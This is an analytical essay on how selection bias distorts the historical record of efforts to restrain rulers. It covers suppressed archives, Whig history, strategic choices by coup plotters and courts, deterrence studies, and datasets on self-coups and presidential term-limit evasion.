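During Guatemala's civil war, from 1960 to 1996, the National Police helped a series of military-dominated governments hunt down trade unionists, students and opposition politicians. Officials told the postwar truth commission that the police had no files on this. In July 2005, staff of the country's human rights ombudsman found the police archive while inspecting a munitions depot in Guatemala City. It held about 80 million mouldering pages, some dating back to the nineteenth century.

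Some of the papers concerned Edgar Fernando García, a student and union leader who disappeared in February 1984. His wife, Nineth Montenegro, helped found an organisation of relatives of the disappeared and campaigned for years, so many people knew he was missing, but the police had hidden who took him. Investigators found papers recommending four policemen for medals for an operation at the place and on the day he vanished. In 2010 a court sentenced two of them to 40 years in prison.

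Police forces that make people disappear still have to pay, promote and decorate their staff, so a repressive government may document its victories in detail and then lock the documents away. Historians can learn a good deal if the files are opened. The archive is less useful for studying the countryside. The truth commission registered 42,275 victims individually, but it estimated that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared. Most of those it could identify were Maya. Many had taken no part in any resistance. A village leader who did stand up to the local army commander was much less likely than García to have someone campaigning for him in the capital.

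### The suppressions that nobody can name

Historians know about Qi, Cordus and García because each suppression partly failed. A brother lived, a daughter hid some scrolls, and the Guatemalan police kept their records. Like the damaged planes that returned in Wald's study, these are the cases that survived. They show that powerful people try to erase the record and sometimes do great damage to it. But because nobody can cite a complete success, these cases can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

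A longer list of examples would not solve the problem. The historian De Baets has collected attacks on history and historians for almost half a century, and believes they are increasing (*In Defense of History*, 2023). He concedes that recent cases are generally easier to collect than old ones, but says he sees an increase even after allowing for this. He may be right, but he has to judge how much to allow, because the old cases he would need to work it out are the ones that are hard to find.

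### Failures that everybody knows

Failed attempts at restraint can survive in the record, as Cicero's did. He spent the last months of his life attacking Mark Antony in speeches to the Senate and people, and in 43 BC Antony and his allies had him killed. More than 900 letters to and from him survive, making the last years of the Republic one of the best-documented periods in ancient history. The winners did not try very hard to erase their opponents from memory. In the speech in Tacitus, Cordus points out that even the victor had left statues of Brutus and Cassius standing. Augustus presented himself as the restorer of the Republic, so he had some reason to let people remember it fondly.

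Germany's Weimar Republic, which Hitler dismantled in 1933, may be the most closely studied failure of restraint in modern times. Refugees began explaining it while the Nazis were still in power. The economist Alexander Gerschenkron, who had left Austria after Germany annexed it, published a book in 1943 that put much of the blame on the Junkers, who owned the large estates in eastern Germany. Two years later the Allied armies captured tons of German government files.

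Rome and Weimar show that failures of restraint don't always disappear from the record. Still, the evidence about Weimar is so good largely because foreign armies defeated Hitler after German institutions had failed to stop him. When a regime survives, the evidence can be much harder to find, as in North Korea. In August 1956 several senior members of the ruling party criticised Kim Il Sung at a meeting of its central committee. Kim's supporters shouted them down, and he purged them. His family still rules, and its archives are closed. Historians know about the challenge mainly from the reports of Soviet and East European diplomats, which became available only after those diplomats' own governments had fallen.

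The failures that become famous are also unusual, because they ended a whole constitution in a powerful state, with terrible consequences. Someone who knows Rome and Weimar well has learned a lot about collapse but little about smaller failures, such as a provincial assembly whose governor stopped calling it into session.

Successful restraint can also disappear from the record. Trouillot's largest example of silence is the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew their masters and then defeated a French army. By almost any definition, they restrained a powerful actor. Western historians still neglected the revolution, and Trouillot argues that this neglect began while it was happening, because contemporaries could not conceive of such an event. Closed governments hide successes for other reasons. When Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in October 1964,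 partly because he had been acting without them, they concealed the removal by announcing that he had asked to retire because of his age and health.

### Restrainers write histories too

Groups that bring down a ruler have the same interest in shaping the record as rulers who crush a parliament. Butterfield (1931) gave the classic account of the result in *The Whig Interpretation of History*. The Whigs were the English party that championed Parliament against the Crown. Butterfield used their name for the habit of siding with Protestants and Whigs, praising revolutions "provided they have been successful", and telling the past as a story that leads up to the present and justifies it. According to an essay from the American Historical Association, his particular targets were grand narratives about the growth of personal liberty and of Parliament's authority. These narratives supply many of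 the standard examples of restraint.

Whig historians seldom remove failures from the record, but they often rename them. In 1685 the Duke of Monmouth landed in the west of England to overthrow the Catholic king James II, lost a battle and was beheaded. Three years later William of Orange landed in the same part of the country with a much larger army, and James fled. The first attempt is called the Monmouth Rebellion and the second the Glorious Revolution, and people who list attempts to restrain the Stuart kings tend to remember only the second. The Elizabethan courtier John Harington had already written that treason never prospers because "if it prosper, none dare call it treason." Anyone who wants to count the failures has to look for them under headings like rebellion, mutiny and conspiracy.

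Winners also blacken the reputations of the rulers they remove. Tacitus says near the start of the *Annals* that people falsified the histories of Tiberius, Caligula, Claudius and Nero out of fear while they lived, and wrote them with fresh hatred after they died. After Henry Tudor's army killed Richard III at Bosworth in 1485, Henry dated his own reign from the day before the battle, which made Richard's soldiers traitors, and writers under the Tudors later portrayed Richard as a monster. The worse a fallen ruler's reputation, the more his removal looks like restraint rather than one ambitious man replacing another, so the record may count some removals as successful restraint when they weren't.

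Butterfield thought the Whig tilt was built into the way people write general history. Tory and Catholic writers produced partisan histories too, but he thought general history did not naturally lean their way, and that combining opposing partisan accounts would not produce a true one. Specialists kept correcting the Whig version of particular episodes, including the quarrel between Charles I and his parliaments, but general historians fitted the corrections into the old story without changing its outline. Butterfield concluded that the more a writer abridges, the more Whig the history becomes. The observation is shrewd, though he gives no count of histories on either side to support it. It is a concern for arguments about AI because they may summarize the whole of English constitutional history in a sentence or two.

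### Choosing among historians

The political scientist Lustick (1996) argued in *History, Historiography, and Political Science* that social scientists who build datasets often import this bias, even though they read specialists and apply fixed definitions. They rarely work from archives. They code historians' accounts into categories, but historians of the same period disagree about what happened and which events were important. Researchers are naturally drawn to accounts that fit their existing concepts and theories, so if they don't ask why they chose one historian over another, they are selecting their evidence without noticing.

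Charles I shows how much can depend on that choice. In older liberal accounts, such as S. R. Gardiner's, Parliament wins a long constitutional struggle against an overreaching king. From the 1970s, Conrad Russell and other revisionists described parliaments with little power and little desire for confrontation. They attributed Charles's downfall to a war with his Scottish subjects, whose army occupied northern England in 1640 and left him unable to rule without a parliament. A researcher who relies on Gardiner will record that a legislature restrained a king, while one who relies on Russell might give most of the credit to an invading army. They would draw different lessons even though both included the case and agreed on how it ended.

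Lustick believed that researchers could use history responsibly by studying the pattern of disagreement among historians, rather than treating any one account as the past itself. Twenty-five years later, Møller and Skaaning (2021) judged in *The Ulysses Principle* that social scientists had dealt poorly with confirmation bias, the pull towards agreeable accounts that had worried Lustick, and with convenience sampling, the use of whichever histories are easiest to get. They argued that researchers should bind themselves with rules for selecting historical work, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Møller sounds more positive in Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited*, where he says that practice is clearly much better than it was, though many social scientists still take observations from history without any significant rules.

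Of the two, convenience probably explains more of the lost failures. For centuries the kingdom of Aragon, in what is now Spain, had a judge called the Justicia who could protect people from the king's officers. In 1591 the Justicia, Juan de Lanuza, raised troops to keep out Philip II's army, and Philip had him beheaded. Zaragoza has a monument to Lanuza, but a researcher who relies on the most accessible English-language books will read about Magna Carta long before reading about him.

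### Which failures are missing

The failures most likely to be missing are the ones that ended early. If the secret police arrest three officers before they have recruited anyone else, there may be no event for a historian to find. Local failures are also at risk, because a town council that loses to a governor seldom has a chronicler of its own. So are bloodless ones, in which a minister objects and finds himself ambassador to somewhere distant. All of these are harder still to find in a closed regime, where the government that won also controls the archive and the newspapers. (Confrontations that nobody began are missing too, but no archive could supply those.)

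The same features also hide successes, such as a coup that a colleague quietly talks a general out of. Whether lost records make restraint look more or less common therefore depends on which kind of case is lost more often, and that probably varies from place to place. In open countries, the missing cases may well be mostly successes. A court that blocks an unlawful order in its first week gets a paragraph in the newspaper, whereas a failure can lead to a scandal, an inquiry and several books. In closed regimes, failures seem more likely to make up most of the missing cases, since a ruler can usually crush an objection and suppress news of it. But this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that restraint rarely works in closed regimes, which is one of the things we would need the missing records to establish.

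The evidence therefore doesn't justify a general correction in either direction. Someone who argues that restraint must have failed more often than it seems, because the victors wrote the histories, is guessing. So is someone who assumes that the missing cases resemble the known ones. Arithmetic can help determine how many missing cases it would take to overturn a particular count. The most promising sources for finding missing cases are writers who had little stake in who won, such as the annalists of Lu who noted a murder in Qi, or the foreign diplomats who reported on Kim's central committee.

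## Which confrontations never happen?

Even a complete archive would hold no record of a power grab that a leader briefly considered and then dropped. Leaders, courts and parliaments all tend to start confrontations when they expect to win. This filtering, called strategic selection, can make institutions look weaker or stronger than they are, depending on which side avoids the confrontation.

### When a leader decides whether to try

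Suppose a leader would gain B from a successful power grab and lose C from a failed one, and that an attempt would succeed with probability p. The expected payoff is pB − (1 − p)C. If doing nothing is worth zero, an attempt is worthwhile only when that payoff is positive, which means when

**p > C / (B + C)**

*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) applies this reasoning to military coups. If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, the coup leader needs a better than even chance of succeeding. If failure means a firing squad, and he counts that loss as three times the gain, he needs a chance above 75 percent.

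Doing nothing can also harm a leader. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. If inaction would bring a loss of D, the threshold falls to (C − D) / (B + C). With B and C both at 1 and D at 0.8, any chance of success above 10 percent justifies acting, so a leader who expects prison when he leaves office may accept odds that a more secure leader would refuse.

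Now take an invented set of 100 countries whose leaders all want more power and act only when p is above 0.5.

| | Countries | Chance an attempt would succeed | Attempts | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong institutions | 60 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak institutions | 40 | 0.8 | 40 | 8 |

Power stays in check in about 68 of the 100 countries. Institutions stopped about eight of the 40 leaders who tried to escape restraint, and the other 60 leaders never tried. A historian who counts only the attempts may conclude that restraint works 20 percent of the time. If all 100 leaders had tried regardless of the odds, institutions would have stopped about 62 of them.

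The count can also fail to show an improvement. Suppose 20 of the weak countries reform their courts, and the chance of a successful power grab there drops to 0.4, so their leaders stop trying. Institutions stop four of the remaining 20 attempts, and the recorded success rate of restraint is still 20 percent, although power now stays in check in 84 countries. Any recorded success rate for self-coups, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes more power, likewise covers only the leaders who chose to try.

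However, the quiet countries are less secure than their history suggests. If a loyal new palace guard raised the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.6 in each of the 60 countries, all 60 leaders would try and about 36 would succeed, which no one could have predicted from the record of attempts.

### When a court picks its fights

Courts and legislatures also avoid confrontations they expect to lose, and this produces the opposite error. Suppose a ruler issues 100 unlawful orders. For 30 of them, he would obey a ruling against the order with probability 0.9, and for the other 70, with probability 0.2. A court that can tell them apart and wants to avoid humiliation rules only against the 30. He obeys about 27 times, so the court appears to win 90 percent of its confrontations. If it had ruled against all 100 orders, he would have obeyed about 41 times.

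*Marbury v. Madison*, the best-known victory of an American court, was partly an act of avoidance. In his last days as president in 1801, John Adams filled a batch of new judicial posts with members of his Federalist party. His successor, Thomas Jefferson, refused to deliver some of the commissions, including William Marbury's, and Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order delivery. Congress, which Jefferson's party controlled, repealed the law that had created new circuit courts, passed another that kept the Supreme Court from sitting for 14 months, and began to impeach a Federalist judge, John Pickering. Many Federalists thought Chief Justice John Marshall would be next.

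In February 1803 Marshall's Court held that Marbury had a right to his commission but that the Court could not order its delivery, because the provision under which he had sued was unconstitutional. According to the Federal Judicial Center, this was the first time the Supreme Court invalidated a law passed by Congress. But the provision had enlarged the Court's own jurisdiction, so striking it down left Jefferson with no order to disobey, and Marbury never got the job. Six days later, in *Stuart v. Laird*, the Court upheld the repeal of the circuit courts, which mattered more to Jefferson, although Marshall had privately confessed to "strong constitutional scruples" about part of the new arrangement.

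Knight and Epstein's *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy* (1996) models these events as a game. It assumes that Marshall cared most about judicial review (the power to strike down laws), then about the structure of the courts, and least about appointments, while Jefferson cared most about structure, then appointments, then judicial review. Both men had to guess how likely Congress was to remove Marshall if Jefferson asked it to. The model reproduces what happened if both thought removal more likely than not and Jefferson also favoured judicial review. On this account, the retreat in *Stuart* did more than the ruling in *Marbury* to save Marshall from impeachment.

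Knight and Epstein chose the rankings and weights themselves, from historical sources, and they accept that different ones would give different results. It is also unclear how much danger Marshall was in, since the Senate acquitted the next Federalist judge it tried, Samuel Chase. But Marshall was certainly frightened, and he suggested to Chase that Congress might be given the power to reverse the Court's legal opinions instead of removing judges for them. Histories of this kind also call for some caution. A contribution to a bicentennial symposium, *Marbury v. Madison* (2003), calls the familiar tale of a partisan war on the judiciary "a story we have been telling ourselves", and traces it to biographers and scholars of the early twentieth century.

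Knight and Epstein contrast Jefferson with Boris Yeltsin, who suspended Russia's Constitutional Court in the autumn of 1993. The court had declared his decree dissolving parliament unconstitutional within hours. When it resumed work in 1995, a new law stopped it from opening cases on its own initiative, and it largely upheld Yeltsin's decrees on the use of troops in Chechnya. The later court had fewer open defeats, but hardly because it had grown stronger.

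A court that controls its own docket can be cautious in choosing cases as well as in deciding them. Epstein, Segal and Victor, in *Dynamic Agenda-Setting on the United States Supreme Court*, reasoned that American justices consider how other branches will react when they choose which cases to hear. Congress can rewrite a statute if it dislikes the Court's reading of it, but it cannot easily override a constitutional ruling. They therefore expected the justices to favour constitutional cases under certain political conditions. A researcher who reads only the decisions would miss this caution in choosing cases.

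### When both sides choose

Either side could have prevented most open confrontations by giving way, so the ones that occur are mostly those in which neither did. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1982; published in a law journal in 1984) works out how this selection affects lawsuits.

Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has an 80 percent chance of winning, she expects to gain $70,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $90,000. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. They will go to court only if her estimate of her chances exceeds his by more than 20 percentage points. Disagreements that large are most likely in close cases, since both sides can usually recognise a claim that is almost certain to fail or succeed. Priest and Klein concluded that, under certain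 conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, however strong or weak claims are in general.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, report that nearly all models of litigation, and a large body of evidence, support the first part of this argument, that disputes which reach trial are not a random sample. Most other models do not support the second part, the 50 percent prediction. The size of the bias is also in doubt. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) uses records from New York in which the average settlement was very close to the average judgment. That could mean there is little or no selection, although versions of the usual selection models can fit the same figures.

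Kings and parliaments also bargain, and the plainly weaker side often concedes in private. They are more likely to fight when they disagree about who would win, as in 1642, when many supporters of both Charles I and Parliament expected a single battle to settle the matter. If so, parliaments might win about half of their open fights whether they usually get their way in a country or almost never do.

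### Threats that work leave no crisis

Scholars of international relations met the same difficulty in studying deterrence. A threat works best when the other side never challenges it, which leaves no crisis to study. In the 1980s several books used case studies of crises to argue that rational deterrence theory fails. In its simplest form, this theory holds that a state is less likely to attack when it believes the defender will fight. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, replied that the crises did not show that the theory fails, and that the books' generalisations were impressive as history but were not a rival theory. George and Smoke, whose work they had criticised, answered in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy* (1989) that even Achen and Snidal accepted that case studies had helped develop theory.

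Scholars have also disagreed about how often threats succeed once a crisis has begun. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend a third party, and judged that the threat had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same evidence and accepted only about ten of the cases, at most two of them successes. They rejected most of the others because they saw too little proof that the challenger had seriously meant to attack or that the defender had meant to fight. A challenger that never meant to attack cannot have been deterred, but the documents that would show its intentions are often missing or ambiguous.

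Fearon (2002) argues in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that the two counts differ for a reason neither pair of researchers had noticed. An opportunist challenges only a defender he expects to back down, so he is likely to retreat if the defender stands firm. Someone who challenges a defender with a reputation for fighting has usually accepted the risk already, so a further threat won't deter him. Believable threats prevent crises, but in the crises that still occur, the more believable threats should therefore fail more often. Lebow and Stein kept only the cases where both sides seemed serious, which are the cases where threats were least likely to work.

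Fearon contrasts two crises. In 1914 Austria expected Serbia to resist its ultimatum, so Serbia's mobilisation made no difference. In the Venezuelan debt dispute of 1903, German diplomats had not expected the United States to object when Germany sent gunships to collect. Theodore Roosevelt massed warships in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it had little reason to be sure he would go to war. Fearon picked these crises to illustrate his argument, so they are weaker evidence for it than a fresh sample would be. But the same reasoning applies to restraint. A supreme court that presidents have obeyed for a century may do badly in its rare confrontations, because only a president who has already decided to accept the consequences will defy it.

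### Correcting for attempts that nobody made

Coups provide better data because there have been hundreds of them. Zhu's figures include 491 attempts from 1950 to 2023, of which 245 succeeded. The rates by type of government are as follows.

| Type of government | Coup attempts per 100 country-years | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 2.3 | 52% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56% |
| Dominant party | 3.2 | 54% |
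| Rule by one strongman | 7.7 | 44% |
| Military | 17.2 | 48% |

Coup attempts were more than seven times as frequent under military governments as in democracies, but close to half succeeded everywhere. This is roughly what one would expect if plotters in every country waited for similar odds and good odds came up more often under military rule. The success rate measures how often attempts removed a leader, which is different from how often they restrained one. Some coups do restrain a leader, such as the 2010 coup in Niger against a president who was extending his rule, but others are themselves power grabs.

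Zhu treats the gain from success and the loss from failure as roughly equal and infers that plotters need at least an even chance of success. The overall success rate of 49.9 percent does not fit that very well. If every plotter had at least an even chance, and most had better, clearly more than half of the attempts should have succeeded. In an earlier version, *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (2024), Zhu suggests that some plotters are irrational or acting to save themselves. Others may overrate their chances. The data are good evidence that plotters are selective, but not that they all require at least a 50 percent chance.

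To allow for this selectiveness, Zhu uses a version of the two-equation selection model that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. The first equation estimates how likely a coup attempt was in each country and year, from things like the type of government and the state of the economy. The second estimates how likely an attempt was to succeed if it occurred. The model links the unexplained parts of the two equations. If officers launch a coup in a country where the first equation rated one very unlikely, they probably knew something that the researcher doesn't, perhaps that the palace guard was about to change sides. The model adjusts the second equation according to how unlikely the attempt was.

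The correction works only if its assumptions are roughly right. The usual version assumes that the unexplained parts follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. To avoid relying entirely on that assumption, the researcher also needs at least one factor that affects whether a confrontation occurs but has no separate effect on who wins. Wald needed outside information about where bullets land for much the same reason. Such factors are hard to find. The date when a president's term expires gives him a reason to act that year, but it may also affect who wins, because his allies may begin to desert him as the date approaches.

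Zhu uses a country's number of previous coups in this role. This choice is doubtful because a ruler who has survived two coups may split his army into rival units to make a third fail. The results also vary with the specification. The correlation between the unexplained parts can range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that hidden factors which encourage attempts also help them succeed. The estimate is 0.90 in Zhu's main model, 0.39 with only weak statistical support in a second model that uses the time since the last coup, and 0.71 in the earlier version, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Strategic selection among plotters is very plausible on other grounds, but these models don't establish how strong it is.

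Standard selection models assume that raising a factor always moves the probability of an outcome in one direction. Signorino and Tarar (2006) show that this assumption fails for many of the factors in deterrence, where both sides are making choices. For example, making a defender somewhat stronger might turn an easy conquest into a war, while making it much stronger would prevent the challenge.

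### Two stages of democratic decline

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) applies a two-stage approach to democratic decline, a subject closer to restraint. It examines first whether a democracy avoids an episode of decline, and then whether a democracy already in decline stops short of becoming an autocracy. The study uses ratings from the V-Dem project, which scores how democratic countries are on a scale from 0 to 1. An episode begins when a country's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total loss reaches 0.10.

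From 1900 to 2019, democracies spent a combined 4,374 years at risk of starting to decline, and a decline began in 96 of those years. Democracy survived only 19 of the 84 episodes that had ended, or 23 percent. Someone who studied only declining democracies would therefore find that they usually collapse, but would miss the roughly 98 percent of years in which no decline began. Still, if every democracy ran the average risk of about 2.2 percent every year, only about 41 percent would get through 40 years without an episode.

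The two stages also have different correlates. Richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but wealth made no detectable difference among those already in decline. Someone who studied only democracies in decline might therefore have concluded that wealth was irrelevant. Democratic neighbours showed the reverse pattern. Courts that constrained the executive were associated with better outcomes at both stages, which gives some reason to hope that judges can restrain a leader who has already begun to dismantle democracy.

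Part of that last result may come from how V-Dem measures judicial constraints, since the measure includes whether the executive respects court rulings. A high score therefore partly reflects restraint that is already working. Boese and colleagues use the previous year's scores to reduce this problem, and they make no firm causal claims. Legislatures showed no clear effect at either stage, but *Deterring Dictatorship* (2020), a working paper by the same researchers a year earlier, found that stronger legislative constraints went with a lower risk of decline. The evidence on legislatures evidently depends on the choice of model.

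The model needs factors that affect only the first stage. It uses the number of earlier episodes in the country and the share of other countries that are becoming more or less democratic. But a worldwide retreat from democracy could plausibly also help a leader finish what he has started, for instance because foreign governments have stopped objecting. If it does, the second-stage results would be somewhat inaccurate.

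### Why quiet is not proof of restraint

A year without a power grab isn't necessarily a success for institutions, because the leader may not have wanted more power. Suppose that in the earlier example an attempt would succeed with probability 0.8 in all 100 countries, and that 60 of the leaders don't want more power. The other 40 try, institutions stop about eight of them, and 60 countries stay quiet, which is the same record as before. But if all 100 leaders had tried, institutions would have stopped about 62 of them in the first version and 20 in this one.

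Some leaders do not want to stay in power. Nelson Mandela left office in 1999 after one term, although South Africa's constitution allowed him two. His departure is very little evidence of whether the country's courts could have removed him, so a researcher who calculates the courts' success rate across all office-holders, instead of across attempts to hold on to power, should not count it as a success for the courts.

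Other leaders have no need to grab power because they already have it. Mexico had no coup attempts in Zhu's data between 1950 and 2000, when one party held the presidency throughout. For most of that period, the president also dominated Congress and in effect chose his successor. In 2008 Vladimir Putin obeyed Russia's limit of two consecutive presidential terms by becoming prime minister under an ally, and he returned to the presidency four years later. There may also be no clash because the institution has given up, as when a court stops hearing cases against the government.

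Sometimes we can see what a leader does when an obstacle disappears. Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 1998 to 2002 without the two-thirds majority in parliament he would have needed to change the constitution on his own. In 2010 his alliance won two-thirds of the seats, and within a year it had passed a new constitution. This suggests a shortage of votes had held him back the first time, though his aims may also have changed during eight years in opposition.

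## How often does restraint succeed when failures are counted?

Modern leaders who tried to seize more power or stay in office too long were stopped in roughly a fifth to a third of cases, according to several groups of researchers who listed failed attempts as well as successful ones. The range is wide partly because the researchers disagree about what counts as an attempt. For earlier centuries, the best substitute for such lists is a record of how often 32 European parliaments met, which at least includes the parliaments that kings stopped summoning.

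### Self-coups by elected leaders

In December 2024 the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright wrote in Asia Times that they had recorded 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with only half of ordinary coup attempts. This means at most nine of the 46 self-coups failed.

The self-coup dataset, which Chin and Wright described as forthcoming, includes only cases in which a leader took or sponsored a concrete, observable and illegal action against other people in the government to stay in office longer or gain power. Over half of the attempts targeted the legislature or the courts, and about 40 percent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. The list includes Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and his vice president to overturn the 2020 election. It excludes dictators, as well as elected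 leaders who prolong their rule by legal means. When Evo Morales of Bolivia got approval to run again in 2017, Chin and Wright thought this might harm democracy but did not consider it a self-coup, because the procedure was constitutional. The dataset is separate from Colpus, the list of coup types that Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced in *Varieties of Coups D'état*.

A month later the journalist Gwynne Dyer claimed the opposite in a New Zealand newspaper, the Otago Daily Times. In his column *'Self-coup' bids inspired by Trump*, he wrote that turning oneself from an elected president into a dictator is tricky and that "most people who try it fail". His examples were Trump, Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, whose martial law had just collapsed within hours. All three cases were recent and came from countries that get a lot of foreign news coverage. If all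 three are on Chin and Wright's list, they make up at least a third of its failures. The column omits Kais Saied of Tunisia, who dismissed parliament in July 2021 and was still in power more than three years later. Even in South Korea, Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980 had carried out successful self-coups.

Becoming a dictator is harder than getting away with one illegal act, as Dyer could point out, but three failures can't show how often either happens.

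The four-in-five figure also needs careful interpretation, because leaders choose when to act. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that ordinary coups succeed about half the time for this reason. Presidents have more to lose than colonels and may wait for better odds, so the gap between 80 and 50 percent may reflect presidents' caution as much as the weakness of the institutions they attack.

Chin and Wright add that a third of these self-coups happened in the past decade. That doesn't establish that elected leaders have become more likely to try one, because there are many more elected leaders now than in 1950. To find out, a researcher would have to divide each decade's count by the number of democracies at the time.

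### Why the lists disagree

Other researchers have counted many more events. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combines eight existing datasets with original research, and *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) draws on eleven datasets. Zhu studied ordinary coups and also compiled a list of leaders who overstayed or tried to.

| List | Years | Events | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
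| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | 46 | An illegal act by an elected leader to gain power or stay in office |
| Zhu | 1945–2023 | 83 | An attempt by any leader to stay beyond the original term |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | 147 | A rapid, illegitimate move by any sitting leader to keep or extend power |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | 495 | An event in which any leader significantly reduces the limits on his power |

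Much of the difference comes from who is eligible, since only Chin and Wright restrict their count to elected leaders. Speed also matters, so a leader who spends six years filling the courts with friends may belong on Baturo and Tolstrup's list but not on Goldsmith's. Zhu dropped 229 of the 279 leaders in Baturo and Tolstrup's data because they had gained power without trying to stay in office longer, then added 33 cases from other sources.

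Even the standard example of a self-coup is hard to classify. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution, and the Spanish term for a self-coup, *autogolpe*, became popular because of him. Zhu dates his attempt to overstay to the following year, when a new constitution let him run again. Zhu also counts Vladimir Putin's spell as prime minister from 2008, which fails Chin and Wright's test because it broke no law. Goldsmith found that scholars don't agree even on where and when self-coups have happened. He set aside 90 further incidents that did not fully meet his criteria, nearly two in five of all those he considered.

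These choices affect the success rate too. In Zhu's data, 64 of the 83 attempts succeeded, or 77 percent. All 25 leaders who abolished term limits, declared themselves president for life, or delayed or cancelled elections succeeded, compared with 26 of the 37 who sought permission to run again. None of the three who refused to accept an election defeat succeeded, though Zhu's text mentions a fourth who did. Zhu infers that a leader's control over the army, the courts and the legislature matters more than whether his method is legal. The leaders who dare to cancel an election are the ones nobody can stop, so a weaker leader who tried it might fail.

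Zhu combines repeated attempts by the same leader into a single entry, which may raise the figure. Carlos Menem of Argentina won the right to a second consecutive term in 1994 but failed to get a third in 1999, and a career like his can be recorded as one success and no failures. Zhu also counts as successes both Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who gained one extra term and then left, and Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled Belarus since 1994.

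The 495 takeovers can't be used to calculate a success rate if we take their definition literally. A leader who tries to escape the limits on his power and fails hasn't reduced them, so his attempt doesn't count as a takeover.

The lists also differ in how early they start counting an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54 percent of cases excluding conspiracies, or 41 percent including them. Chin and Wright's list leaves out conspiracies, so it misses any self-coup that colleagues stopped before the leader broke the law. Lists of ordinary coups also have gaps. According to the Illinois Data Bank, 47 of the events in the Cline Center's 2026 revision came from checking Colpus.

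### Presidents at the end of their terms

Researchers can count outcomes better for term limits because each limit has an expiry date, and they can list the dates before finding out what the presidents did. Such a list is called a sampling frame. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers countries whose constitutions have limited presidential terms at any time since 2000, except some very small countries and a few with unusual arrangements, such as Bosnia and Herzegovina with its three presidents. It lists 234 expiry dates in 106 countries up to August 2018. A president who wins an extension and then reaches a second deadline appears twice.

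The researchers found 60 attempts to evade presidential term limits, of which 40 succeeded, meaning the president stayed past the end of his term. In six of the 60, the person who stood to benefit was a past or future president. At least a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, and about half did when the strongest democracies were excluded. Leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections made 46 of the attempts. Nobody simply ignored the constitution, and 40 of the attempts relied on amending it. The others involved writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms, asking a court to reinterpret the limit, installing a loyal successor, or delaying the election.

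Of every nine presidents who reached the end of their terms, then, about six left without trying to stay, two stayed, and one tried to stay and failed. The same data correctly support both an optimistic reading, that about seven in nine left on time, and a pessimistic one, that about two in three of those who tried to stay succeeded.

Some of those who left quietly may have been deterred. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but dropped the idea because he knew it would never succeed. Versteeg and colleagues do not count him because he took no action.

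Other cases were harder to classify. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia harassed his opponents to get an amendment through, then abandoned it the day before it was due in parliament, when he realised he might lose. The researchers count this as a failed attempt. When supporters of Cristina Fernández de Kirchner suggested a third term for her in 2012, large crowds protested. She never took any step herself, so the essay says this was not a true attempt, although one of its footnotes counts it. Cases like Chiluba's help explain why a third of these attempts failed, against fewer than a fifth of the self-coups. Opponents can defeat an amendment while it is still a proposal, but a self-coup is counted only after the leader has broken the law.

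As in Zhu's data, more ambitious proposals succeeded more often. All 16 proposals to abolish term limits passed, but only four of the 15 proposals for one more term did. Versteeg and colleagues think the difference has more to do with the presidents than with the proposals, because a president strong enough to abolish the limit has no reason to seek only one more term.

### What stopped the others

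Fifteen of the 20 failures were attempts to amend the constitution. In 12 of these, the president met unexpected resistance, usually from broad public opposition. In Paraguay in 2017, Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers and the help of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. The Senate approved the amendment, an opposition party called its supporters into the streets, and protesters set fire to the Congress building. Protesters also burned the parliament in Burkina Faso. Four of the 12 presidents backed down quickly, while the other eight pressed on, often harassing and intimidating opponents.

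Versteeg and colleagues suggest two reasons these presidents misjudged their chances. People under an authoritarian government often hide what they think, so the president can't tell how popular he is. An amendment is also a public event with a date, which gives parties, unions, students and clergy who agree on little else a reason to act together.

Chin and Wright explain failed self-coups differently. They find that most collapsed when military and party leaders deserted the president. The two findings are compatible because an amendment takes months and needs votes, which gives a crowd time to gather. A self-coup may be over in a day, and its success depends on whether soldiers and officials obey. They add that large protests can make soldiers nervous enough to change sides.

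The figure of 12 in 15 covers only the failed amendments, and some of the 25 successful ones also met resistance, so the evidence for protest is weaker than it looks. In Cameroon in 2008, riots broke out partly over Paul Biya's plan to remove term limits. His forces killed dozens of people, and the amendment passed. Versteeg and colleagues may still be right that broad movements are the best defence.

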